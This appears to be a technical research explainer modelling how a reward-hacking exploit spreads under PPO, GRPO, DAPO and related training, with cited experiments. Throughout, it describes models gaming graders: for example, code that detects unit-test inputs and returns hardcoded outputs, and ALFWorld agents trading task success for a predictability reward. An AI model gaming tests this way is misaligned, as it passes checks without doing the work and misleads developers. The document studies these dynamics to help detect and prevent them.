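# How PPO clipping, group normalization, Adam and reward whitening change the growth of an exploit in policy-gradient training

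## The growth of an exploit before any optimizer machinery is added

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers of language models rely on this method particularly for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The check only approximates what developers want, so a model can sometimes pass it without doing the intended work. Such behavior is called an exploit, and when training reinforces it, the result is usually called reward hacking.

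An exploit that earns more reward than honest work spreads through the model's output. It may spread slowly, or stay rare for most of a run and then take over within a few checkpoints, depending partly on the optimizer. Most current training descends from policy-gradient methods, which move a model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Practitioners add several components to this basic method. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) clips the updates to limit how far one batch of responses can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rescales rewards among responses to the same prompt. Whitening rescales them across a whole batch, and the Adam optimizer gives each parameter its own step size. All of these can change how an exploit grows, and judging how much they change it requires knowing how it grows without them.

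### The training loop and a coding example

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for language models in four steps. The current policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses, generates several responses to a prompt. A grader gives each response a reward. The trainer converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the reward is above or below a baseline such as the average reward. The optimizer then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated policy generates new responses, and the loop repeats.

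Suppose the task is to write a function that passes a set of unit tests. The tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. In the example used from here on, one exploit always passes by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs without computing anything. Honest attempts pass at rate q. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the exploit's average reward is higher than that of honest attempts by Δ = 1 − q. The exploit's share of responses, p, starts at 1%. The example keeps q fixed for simplicity, although in a real run honest attempts usually improve and the gap narrows.

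The sign of the gap determines whether the share grows or shrinks. Rad and colleagues summarize a grader by the rate at which good solutions pass minus the rate at which bad ones pass. In the coding example, that difference is q − 1, or −Δ. In their analysis, bad solutions grow until they dominate whenever the difference is negative. They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, on Python tasks while injecting errors into the rewards. Validation accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. Because the errors were synthetic noise rather than a trick the model had found, the runs support the direction of the drift but don't establish the shape of the curve for a real exploit.

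### The replicator equation and logistic growth

The replicator equation, from population biology, is the simplest model of how a behavior spreads. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely used model in evolutionary game theory. In this equation, a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the amount by which the type's payoff exceeds the population average. The equation describes the growth of an exploit if the types are responses and the payoff is reward.

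The exploit earns 1 and honest attempts earn q on average, so the average reward over all responses is

r̄ = p·1 + (1 − p)·q = q + pΔ.

The exploit's lead over that average is 1 − q − pΔ, which equals (1 − p)Δ. Multiplying the lead by the share gives

dp/dt = Δp(1 − p).

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is the familiar S-shaped curve. It becomes simpler still in terms of the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), a rescaled share that equals −4.6 at 1%, zero at 50% and +4.6 at 99%. Because dz/dp = 1/[p(1 − p)], the chain rule turns the equation into dz/dt = Δ. The log-odds rise in a straight line with slope Δ, and the share is

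p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−z(0) − Δt)).

While the exploit is rare, its share grows exponentially, so doubling takes about as long at 0.01% as at 1%. A straight line through the log-odds at two early checkpoints could predict when the exploit will take over.

### The plain policy gradient

Policy-gradient training does not follow this equation, because the optimizer has no direct hold on the shares. It changes parameters, and the shares follow. A language model turns internal scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. With two behaviors, the difference between their logits is exactly the log-odds z, so z can serve as the model's single parameter. Gradient ascent on the expected reward J = q + pΔ, with learning rate η and nothing else added, then gives

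dz/dt = η·dJ/dz = ηΔ·dp/dz = ηΔp(1 − p).

The share responds to a change in z through the same derivative, dp/dz = p(1 − p), and so

dp/dt = (dp/dz)(dz/dt) = ηΔ[p(1 − p)]².

Because of the square, the log-odds no longer climb at a steady rate. With ηΔ = 1, their speed is 0.0099 when the exploit has a 1% share and 0.25 when it has 50%.

The extra factor of p(1 − p) comes from sampling. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that a single sampled response with probability P and advantage A moves its own logit by η(1 − P)A and every other logit by −ηA times that other response's probability. Li concludes that rare responses learn fast, since 1 − P is close to 1 for them. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) average the same softmax update over all actions and criticize it because rare actions grow very slowly. Both are right, because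 an exploit with a 1% share gets almost the full push whenever it appears, but it appears in only one response out of a hundred.

The bookkeeping for the coding example confirms it. With the average reward as baseline, an exploit response has advantage (1 − p)Δ and pushes the log-odds by η(1 − p) times that amount. An honest response has an average advantage of −pΔ and pushes the log-odds by −ηp times that amount, which is also upward. Weighting the pushes by how often each kind of response occurs gives

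ηΔ[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = ηΔp(1 − p),

the same result as the gradient.

For small p the plain law reduces to dp/dt ≈ ηΔp². Its solution is p(0)/(1 − ηΔp(0)t), so growth is hyperbolic instead of exponential, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. With ηΔ = 1, going from 1% to 2% takes roughly 50 units of time, from 2% to 4% roughly 25, and from 4% to 8% a little over 12. A related but milder pattern in biology is the Allee effect, in which a population grows poorly because it is sparse. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues extend their results on the replicator dynamic to cases where a type's growth depends on its own frequency in a similar way.

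### What the square does to the curve

The plain law has an exact solution for the waiting time. Since p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), separating the variables and integrating gives

ηΔt = F(z(t)) − F(z(0)), with F(z) = 2z + e^z − e^(−z).

When the exploit starts out rare, the term e^(−z) is roughly 1/p and much larger than the others. The wait is therefore close to 1/p(0), compared with about ln(1/p(0)) under logistic growth. The table uses ηΔ = 1 for the plain gradient and a rate constant of 1 for the logistic curve.

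| | Logistic growth | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 1% to 50% | 4.6 | 108 |
| Time from 0.1% to 50% | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| Time from 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 94.9 |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 26.6 |
| Wait-to-rise ratio | 0.55 | 3.6 |
| Share halfway through the wait from 1% to 50% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Share nine-tenths of the way through that wait | 39% | 12% |

The difference between 4.6 and 108 means little by itself. The learning rate multiplies the whole right-hand side of the plain law, so raising it about 23.5 times would also bring the exploit to 50% at time 4.6. Any constant factor rescales the time axis without changing the curve's shape. For example, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) has the same squared law with a 2 in front, because it uses a separate logit for each of two actions and the logits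 move apart at twice the speed. A smaller reward gap also only slows the growth, as long as the gap stays constant. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, Δ is 0.2 and every time in the table becomes five times larger.

The two laws differ in their ratios of times, which such rescaling does not change. Starting the exploit at 0.1% instead of 1% multiplies the time to reach 50% by 1.5 under logistic growth and by 9.4 under the plain gradient. If a developer makes an exploit rarer before reinforcement learning begins, the added delay is therefore short and fixed under logistic growth, but nearly proportional to how much rarer the exploit is under the plain gradient.

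The wait-to-rise ratio divides the time an exploit takes to grow from 1% to 10% of responses by the time it takes to grow from 10% to 90%. It roughly measures how abrupt a takeover looks on a training chart. The ratio is about 0.55 for logistic growth, so the visible rise takes longer than the wait before it. For the plain gradient, it is about 3.6. Growth from 1% to 10% takes nearly 90% of the time needed to get from 1% to 50%, and when nine-tenths of that time has passed, the exploit still appears in only one response out of eight. Extrapolating a straight line in log-odds from early checkpoints would predict the takeover far too late.

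Growth under the plain gradient is also slow near 100%. The law is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so the climb from 90% to 99% takes another 94.9 units. A curve that rises quickly to 90% and then slowly toward 100% fits this law. A logistic curve with the same middle section would approach 100% much sooner.

### How natural gradient and multiplicative weights restore the logistic curve

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is an update rule that does produce the replicator equation. It multiplies the probability of each behavior by e raised to η times its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In the coding example, one step multiplies the exploit's odds by e^η/e^(ηq) = e^(ηΔ), which adds ηΔ to the log-odds whatever the exploit's current share. Hennes and colleagues state that Hedge and the discrete-time replicator equation are the same algorithm when the learner faces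 a single decision and sees the reward of every action.

Natural gradient ascent also produces logistic growth. It measures the size of a step by how much the output distribution changes, rather than by how far the parameters move. To do this, it divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to the parameter. For two behaviors and the parameter z, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), the same factor that slows the exploit's growth under the ordinary gradient when the exploit is rarely sampled. Dividing ηΔp(1 − p) by this factor gives dz/dt = ηΔ, so p grows logistically.

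Rad and colleagues give a third derivation of multiplicative weights. They choose the next policy to maximize expected advantage minus a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The exact solution is the multiplicative-weights step. Developers more commonly penalize divergence from a fixed reference model instead. That penalty pulls the policy back toward where it started, and combining it with ordinary gradient steps does not produce logistic growth.

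Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the effect of the missing division in a small game. A player tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the player also has a useless option that forfeits the round. Hedge's regret, the shortfall from the best fixed choice in hindsight, stayed constant however long the game lasted, while the softmax policy gradient's grew in proportion to the game's length. By the time of the switch, the gradient learner had made tails rare, and the logit of a rare action, such as an exploit at 1%, rises slowly however high its reward. Their remedy, which they call a one-line fix, skips the gradient through the softmax and adjusts the logits directly. A full natural gradient would need the inverse of the Fisher matrix over all parameters, which they note takes a lot of computation, especially for large networks.

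Reinforcement learning is therefore not always equivalent to replicator dynamics. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates exact correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning from structural analogies, in which two models share a form but the match fails under identifiable conditions. By that standard, multiplicative weights with small steps is an exact match for the replicator equation. The plain policy gradient is only analogous to it, because they match in the direction of growth but not in its speed.

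### More than two behaviors

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze the plain gradient for any number of behaviors. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed component policies whose weights are a softmax over trainable logits. The logit of component i changes at a rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄), where wᵢ is the component's weight, rᵢ is its average reward and R̄ is the mixture's average reward. They write that this update "closely resembles, but does not quite recover" the replicator equation, and that natural gradient ascent does recover it.

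They prove that components with less than the highest reward eventually vanish, so the plain law slows the highest-reward exploit but doesn't stop it. They also show that when several components tie for the highest reward, the ratio of a more common one to a less common one keeps growing. Under the replicator equation that ratio stays constant, because equal rewards mean equal growth rates.

Their experiments suggest that the mixture picture can describe a real network. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions tagged A and refuses those tagged B, and Bob does the reverse. GRPO training on A-tagged questions alone moved the probability of Alice from about one half to almost 1. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B-tagged questions of the same kind fell from 0.40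 to zero.

Another of their experiments bears on whether equally rewarded behaviors keep the same ratio during training. They fine-tuned a model on a mix of three policies, which answer questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones, in proportions of 80, 15 and 5. Training on 2025 questions rewards the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. The replicator equation would preserve their 3:1 ratio and so hold the 2025 policy to at most 75%. It reached 81%, as one would expect under the plain law, where the larger policy's lead grows. The evidence is thin because the runs used GRPO, the model's starting shares only approximate the proportions in the data, and the evaluation seems to have taken the most likely token at every step, which inflates whichever behavior is ahead.

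Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, applies the same softmax dynamics to reward hacking. Its toy model has three actions. A faithful solution earns 0.8 on average, because the policy can honestly solve only 80% of the tasks. A hack always earns 1, and the third action earns nothing. When the faithful solution and the hack start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. When the hack starts out much rarer, the policy learns the faithful solution first, then moves to the hack with enough further training.

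To see why the order can flip, suppose the faithful solution starts at 10%, the hack at 1% and failure at 89%. The average reward is 0.09, so the hack has the larger advantage, 0.91 against 0.71. But each logit moves in proportion to share times advantage, which is 0.0091 for the hack and 0.071 for the faithful solution, so the faithful logit rises almost eight times as fast. Under the replicator equation, the hack would gain on the faithful solution from the first step. Under the plain gradient, it loses ground until failures have nearly disappeared. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, so the faithful solution has almost no advantage left, while the hack still has an advantage of 0.2. The dynamics are now those of the two-behavior case with Δ = 0.2, including the long period of little visible change. Geodesic suggests that readers try this in its interactive simulation, where a run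 that seems to have settled on the faithful solution, and would look safe if stopped there, veers sharply toward the hack when they add more steps.

These dynamics are averages, and chance matters a good deal when an exploit is rare. An exploit with a 1% share is absent from about 53% of batches of 64 responses. Geodesic also simulated finite samples with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the others in its group. With small groups and a high learning rate, runs from identical starting points ended in quite different places. Some starting points that led to the faithful solution in the averaged calculation led to the hack when the hack happened to be sampled early.

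Geodesic expects similar dynamics from GRPO, since GRPO coincides with RLOO when the trainer makes one update per batch and doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. That seems right for the broad pattern of early leads and late switches. It doesn't extend to the growth law when GRPO includes the division, because the standard deviation usually changes as the exploit spreads, and a fixed learning rate can't compensate for that.

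### Shared parameters in a neural network

A real network has no separate dial for the exploit. The same parameters, often billions of them, produce both behaviors. Write θ for all of them together and ∇z for the gradient of the log-odds with respect to θ. Gradient ascent on expected reward moves θ at the rate ηΔp(1 − p)∇z, so the log-odds move at

dz/dt = ∇z·(dθ/dt) = ηΔp(1 − p)‖∇z‖²,

and the plain law becomes

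dp/dt = ηΔκ[p(1 − p)]², with κ = ‖∇z‖².

The new factor κ is the squared distance between the average log-probability gradients of exploit and honest responses. It is large when a small parameter change is enough to shift probability from honest work to the exploit, and small when the network barely distinguishes them. A single log-odds parameter gives κ = 1, and separate logits for two actions give κ = 2, the constant in Russell and colleagues' equation.

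If κ stays fixed, it only rescales the learning rate and the curve keeps its shape, but there are reasons to doubt that it stays fixed. Rad and colleagues divide each kind of response into modes, which are recurring ways of writing a solution. Their equations imply that κ is the sum of the squared shares of the modes within each kind. If the exploit and the honest solution each have ten equally common modes, κ is 0.2. In their equations, the better-rewarded kind also concentrates on whichever mode is most common while the other kind stays spread out, so κ would rise toward 1.1. A rise of that size during a takeover would make the takeover more abrupt than the plain law predicts.

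Papers on language models disagree about whether the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly an update on one response moves the model's output on another, stays constant during training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) assumes that it is nearly constant. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, assumes that it depends on the parameters and can change, and reports that the output layer, which enters the kernel directly, changes faster than the rest of the network early in reinforcement learning. Strict constancy is a theorem about infinitely wide networks, so Tomihari's assumption is safer for a model of ordinary size. Still, a modest drift in κ would not restore the logistic curve. That would require κ to vary as 1/[p(1 − p)], making it about 25 times larger when the exploit has a 1% share than when it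 has a 50% share.

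## Group normalization in GRPO

How κ drifts in a particular network is hard to predict. GRPO adds another factor that changes during a takeover, and this one follows directly from the rewards. For each prompt, the trainer samples G responses, subtracts the group's mean reward r̄ from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ.

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by σ changes the plain growth law because σ depends on the pass rate, which rises as an exploit spreads. Subtracting the group mean alone would preserve the law up to a constant.

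*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the advantages for pass-or-fail rewards. If a fraction P of responses passes, each pass receives an advantage of √((1 − P)/P) and each failure receives −√(P/(1 − P)). At a pass rate of 50%, these are 1 and −1. At 1%, a pass receives almost 10 and a failure about −0.1. A pass at the 1% rate therefore gets about ten times as much weight in the update as a pass at the 50% rate.

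### The growth law for very large groups

Suppose the coding task is so hard that honest attempts never pass. Then q = 0, Δ = 1, and the pass rate equals the exploit's share p. In a very large group the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the plain gradient's push on the log-odds by it gives

dz/dt = ηp(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = η√(p(1 − p)),

and multiplying by dp/dz = p(1 − p) gives

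dp/dt = η[p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

Rad and colleagues obtain the same equation, with a minus sign, for the decline of wrong answers under a perfect grader. The exponent of 1.5 is halfway between the replicator equation's 1 and the plain gradient's 2, so normalization cancels half of the penalty that the plain gradient imposes on rare behaviors.

The equation has an exact solution. Since √(p(1 − p)) = 1/(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)), separating the variables and integrating gives

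ηt = H(p(t)) − H(p(0)), with H(p) = 2(2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)).

With η = 1, an exploit that starts at 1% of responses takes 19.7 units of time to reach 50%, because H is −19.7 at 1% and zero at 50%. Under the plain gradient it takes 108. Starting from 0.1% takes 63.2 units, so a start ten times rarer takes 3.2 times as long. The same change makes it take 9.4 times as long under the plain gradient and 1.5 times as long under logistic growth. While the exploit is rare, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Growth from 1% to 10% takes 14.4 units and growth from 10% to 90% takes 10.7, so the wait-to-rise ratio is about 1.35.

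### Groups of 8 or 16

This law assumes that every group's measured standard deviation matches the true one, but actual groups are too small for that. A group of eight responses seldom includes an exploit that makes up 1% of responses, and when all eight fail, the measured standard deviation is zero.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact formula for the update from a single group, which they call the group-standard-deviation identity. If k of the G responses pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The update equals σ times a contrast, which is the average log-probability gradient of the passing responses minus that of the failing ones. Subtracting the mean reward makes the update proportional to σ², and dividing by σ then leaves it proportional to σ.

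If two responses in a group of eight pass, then σ = √12/8 = 0.43, each pass has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The two passes together contribute 2 × 1.73/8 = 0.43 times their average gradient, and the six failures contribute −0.43 times theirs, which matches the identity. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by σ, would multiply the difference between the two average gradients by 0.19 instead of 0.43.

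When all responses pass or all fail, the group produces no update at all. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. If only the exploit passes, the probability of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

At a 1% share this comes to 92% for groups of 8 and 85% for groups of 16.

The growth law for a rare exploit follows from these two formulas. With a single log-odds parameter and q = 0, the contrast between passing and failing responses is exactly 1, so a group pushes the log-odds by σ. When p is far below 1/G, nearly every group that isn't silent contains one exploit. That happens with probability of about Gp, and the push is then √(G − 1)/G. The expected push is

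Gp × √(G − 1)/G = p√(G − 1).

Without division by the standard deviation, the same group would push by (G − 1)/G², for an expected push of p(G − 1)/G. Normalization therefore multiplies the push by G/√(G − 1), which is 3.0 for groups of 8 and 4.1 for groups of 16. Because this factor doesn't depend on p, growth remains hyperbolic, at a rate proportional to p². Raising the learning rate by the same factor would give the same early curve without normalization.

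The shape begins to change only when p exceeds roughly 1/G and groups with several exploits become common. Each exploit then gets a smaller advantage because it shares the group with others. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots this decline for groups of 16 in a coding environment where models learned to cheat the tests. In that plot, an undetected hack has the largest advantage when few other responses in its group pass.

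The times in the table come from averaging σ over the possible values of k and numerically integrating the resulting growth law. All columns use a rate constant of 1 and assume that only the exploit passes.

| | Plain gradient | GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, G = 16 | GRPO, very large G | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 1% to 50% | 108 | 43.6 | 32.6 | 19.7 | 4.6 |
| Time from 1% to 10% | 94.9 | 37.2 | 26.9 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
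| Time from 10% to 90% | 26.6 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| Wait-to-rise ratio | 3.57 | 2.92 | 2.35 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Cost of starting at 0.1% instead of 1% | 9.4 times | 8.9 times | 8.2 times | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |

At ordinary group sizes, GRPO resembles the plain gradient more than the large-group formula suggests. At G = 16, making an exploit ten times rarer before training still multiplies the delay by more than eight. With groups of two, GRPO matches the plain gradient exactly at every share p. The only informative group has one pass and one failure. Its standard deviation is ½ and it occurs with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected push is p(1 − p).

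### Discarding silent groups

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples again until the batch contains only mixed groups. This rule, called dynamic sampling, has a large effect on a rare exploit. If nothing else passes, every mixed group contains at least one exploit, and while the exploit's probability p is small, it usually contains exactly one. Each group in the batch then raises the exploit's log-odds by about √(G − 1)/G, or 0.24 at G = 16, however small p is.

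A constant push on the log-odds produces logistic growth, so an exploit on an otherwise unsolved prompt grows exponentially from the start when measured in optimizer steps, with no long delay. The delay moves to generation, because the trainer must sample about 1/(Gp) groups to find one it can use. The exploit's share would therefore rise much earlier on a plot against optimizer steps than on one against the number of generated responses. In practice, trainers cap the resampling or draw other prompts, which weakens the effect.

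Silent groups are common enough to matter. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of groups of 8 would be silent. For groups of 64, the share would still be 17%, partly because the model solved 11% of the problems either always or never. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of groups with mixed results in actual GRPO runs with groups of 8. On mathematics, it was 45.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model. On logic puzzles, it was 37.2% and 42.8%, respectively.

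When a model never solves a problem honestly, all samples in a group for that problem get the same reward, so their advantages are zero until an exploit appears. The first exploit is then the only success in its group, so it receives the largest advantage that the group size allows. Hard problems are therefore a likely place for an exploit to start, even if they contribute almost nothing to training beforehand.

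Bay and Yearick also compared the three algorithms in a simulation. They gave each of 6,000 prompts its own log-odds parameter, drew the starting pass rates from Big-Math, and trained for 150 steps with groups of 8. On the quarter of prompts that started out hardest, the average pass rate reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The predicted rate of silent groups matched the simulated rate with R² = 0.999. Since each simulated prompt follows the one-parameter model, this match confirms the averaging over groups, but it doesn't show whether a language model, whose prompts share parameters, follows the same curve.

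### Honest successes and small reward gaps

Usually some honest attempts pass too. Dividing the plain law by the standard deviation gives the general law for very large groups:

dp/dt = η(Δ/σ)[p(1 − p)]².

The average reward is q + pΔ. Only honest attempts fail, so the failure rate is Δ(1 − p), and

σ = √((q + pΔ)Δ(1 − p)).

When the exploit is rare, it hardly affects σ, which stays close to √(q(1 − q)). Dividing by σ then scales the gradient by a fixed factor. The exploit's early growth curve has the same shape as under the plain gradient, and its speed is proportional to Δ/σ, or √((1 − q)/q).

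If honest attempts pass half the time (q = 0.5), normalization raises the effective reward gap between the exploit and honest work from 0.5 to 1. At q = 0.8, it raises the gap from 0.2 to 0.5. The relative increase is much larger when honest attempts almost always pass. At q = 0.99, σ is about 0.1, so the gap rises from 0.01 to about 0.1. An exploit that starts at 1% of responses would then need about 1,050 units of time to reach half of them, compared with about 10,800 under the plain gradient.

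The incentive to cheat fades as a model gets better at a task, but it fades more slowly under large-group normalization than under the plain gradient. Cutting the honest failure rate by a factor of 100 slows an exploit's early growth by a factor of 100 under the plain gradient, but by only about 10 under normalization. A model that rarely fails can therefore still learn to avoid its last few failures by cheating, within a training run that would have been too short without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

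Ordinary group sizes reduce this amplification considerably. With q = 0.99 and an exploit share of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no failure and so contribute no gradient. Averaging σ over all groups, counting these as zero, gives an effective gap of about 0.037, which is less than four times the real gap. Reaching 90% of the tenfold amplification would take roughly 200 responses per prompt. Dynamic sampling increases the amplification. If the trainer replaces the groups that contribute no gradient with mixed ones at the same pass rate, the effective gap per optimizer step is about 0.25, or 25 times the real gap.

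The effect of a small gap also depends on why it is small. In the coding example, the gap is small because honest attempts rarely fail, and those failures increase σ. If every honest response instead earns exactly 0.99 and every exploit earns exactly 1, the standard deviation is 0.01 × √(p(1 − p)), and the gap cancels out of the growth law. In a large group, an exploit with a bonus of 0.01 would then spread as fast as one with a bonus of 1.

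*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows this cancellation in language models. Wang trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and added a small reward for correctly predicting the next observation. Completing a task earned 10, while the prediction reward could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. But in groups where every attempt failed, the prediction reward was one of the few things that still differed between attempts, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarged it to about the size the task reward has in other groups. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable, and their prediction accuracy approached 100% while their task success fell to about zero.

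Wang then varied the coefficient of the prediction reward from 0.01 to 0.1. All of these runs collapsed to final success rates of 1% or less, and their advantages were similar in size. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of runs without the prediction reward, which is fairly strong evidence for the mechanism. The problem had also come up outside language models. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) credits the work on Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators, with the observation that normalization can turn minimal reward gaps into illusory advantages.

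### The end of the takeover

Dividing by σ affects the shape of the curve most strongly late in the takeover. As the exploit replaces honest attempts, failures become rarer and σ shrinks, so each remaining failure produces a larger push. In the large-group law, the wait-to-rise ratio is 1.35 at q = 0, 2.8 at q = 0.1, 4.5 at q = 0.5 and 5.2 at q = 0.99. It rises above the plain gradient's ratio of 3.6 once honest attempts pass a little more than a fifth of the time.

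Normalization can therefore make an exploit's takeover look more or less abrupt, depending on how often the model solves the task honestly. If the model almost never does, normalization makes the exploit more common early in training and smooths the curve. On tasks it often solves, the curve keeps nearly the same shape while the exploit is rare, but the rise that follows is shorter.

The same shrinking of σ changes the approach to 100%, and here a claim by Rad and colleagues needs an exception. They write the law in terms of Youden's index J, the pass rate of good solutions minus that of bad ones:

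dp/dt = −η(J/σ)[p(1 − p)]²,

where p is the share of bad solutions. In the coding example the false-positive rate is 1 and J is −Δ, which reproduces the law above. For negative J, they conclude that the remaining share of good solutions shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and that a faster 1/t² decline doesn't occur in this direction.

Their argument holds if the false-positive rate is below 1, because some bad solutions then keep failing and σ stays positive to the end. With a rate of exactly 1, σ approaches √(Δ(1 − p)) and vanishes. Writing u = 1 − p for the honest share gives, late in the takeover,

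du/dt ≈ −η√Δ·u^(3/2), so u ≈ 4/(η²Δt²).

The share of honest responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t². With a real exploit that occasionally fails, it would fall at this rate until the exploit's failures outnumbered those of the remaining honest responses, and more slowly after that. Small groups also bring back the slower decline, because once failures are rare, the responses in nearly every group all receive the same reward and the group provides no learning signal.

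### Training with a deliberately faulty grader

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B with synthetic grading errors, and their runs also allow a test of the speed that the law predicts. They used 10,239 Python problems, groups of 8 and no penalty for divergence from the starting model. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 optimizer steps. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

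| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Accuracy barely moved at J = 0, where the law predicts the reversal. No run used a value of J between −0.1 and 0, so the experiments show only that the boundary lies somewhere in that interval.

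The two settings with J = 0.3 are more informative about normalization because they have the same reward gap but different standard deviations. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.19 for a grader that rejects 70% of correct answers and 0.44 for one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. The large-group law predicts that training starts 2.3 times as fast under the first grader as under the second, and averaging over groups of 8 lowers the prediction to about 1.25 times. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points under the first grader and by 1.8 points under the second, a ratio of 1.8. This matches the predicted direction, but the size of the difference is hard to judge because the predictions use a single pass rate for thousands of problems of very different difficulty.

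The initial difference in σ explains the gap between these two settings better than the formula Rad and colleagues use, which describes the late stage of learning. Their formula predicts that errors fall as 1/t² when there are no false negatives and as 1/t when there are some, so the grader with false positives should have done better, but it did worse. The runs were also far from the late stage, with accuracy still near 15%.

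The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than the law predicts. The magnitude of J/σ is only about 0.2 there, compared with 0.7 at J = 0.3, where the change was slower. Yet the log-odds of a correct answer fell by about 4.5, while even perfect grading raised them by only 0.6. The factor [p(1 − p)]² should have slowed the fall further as correct answers became rare. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it may have written longer responses that reached the length limit and automatically received zero, which would have made the grader even more misleading. The experiment supports the predicted direction of an exploit's growth much better than its predicted speed.

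### Where the exploit's share settles

None of these laws has a resting point short of 0 or 100%. A penalty on divergence from a reference model can create one, and Mroueh analyzed that case before Rad and colleagues did. He treats training as a series of rounds. In each round the model moves to the exact optimum of the normalized reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. If only the exploit passes, the pass rate is again its share, and Mroueh's recursion takes a short form in log-odds:

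zₙ = z_ref + 1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁))),

where z_ref is the exploit's log-odds in the reference model. Mroueh adds a small constant under the root to keep the last term finite.

The last term is always positive, so any fixed point lies above the starting share. Mroueh presents this as proof that GRPO amplifies success, and the result applies equally to success by cheating. Because the term is largest for a rare behavior, the share can also overshoot. With β = 5 and a reference share of 0.1%, the share jumps to about 35% in one round. The term is then much smaller, so the next round pulls the share back to about 0.15%, and the round after that raises it to 14%. Mroueh's simulations with these values also fail to settle.

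He checked the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on some problems climbed quickly to 100%, others oscillated, and those on problems the model had never solved hardly changed. This pattern resembles the recursion, but the improvement was much smaller than it predicts. The run used β = 0.1, which makes the last term at least about 20, enough for the recursion to take any problem with a measurable success rate to nearly 100% in one round. Ordinary gradient steps fall far short of the exact optimum that the recursion assumes, so the recursion is more useful for finding where training could eventually settle than for predicting how fast an exploit will grow.

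With fixed pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the speed of the drift between two behaviors but never its direction. The direction is no longer guaranteed when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as with a diversity bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with four possible answers of different quality and a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. Such a bonus can make the policy settle on a mixture of answers instead of only the best one.

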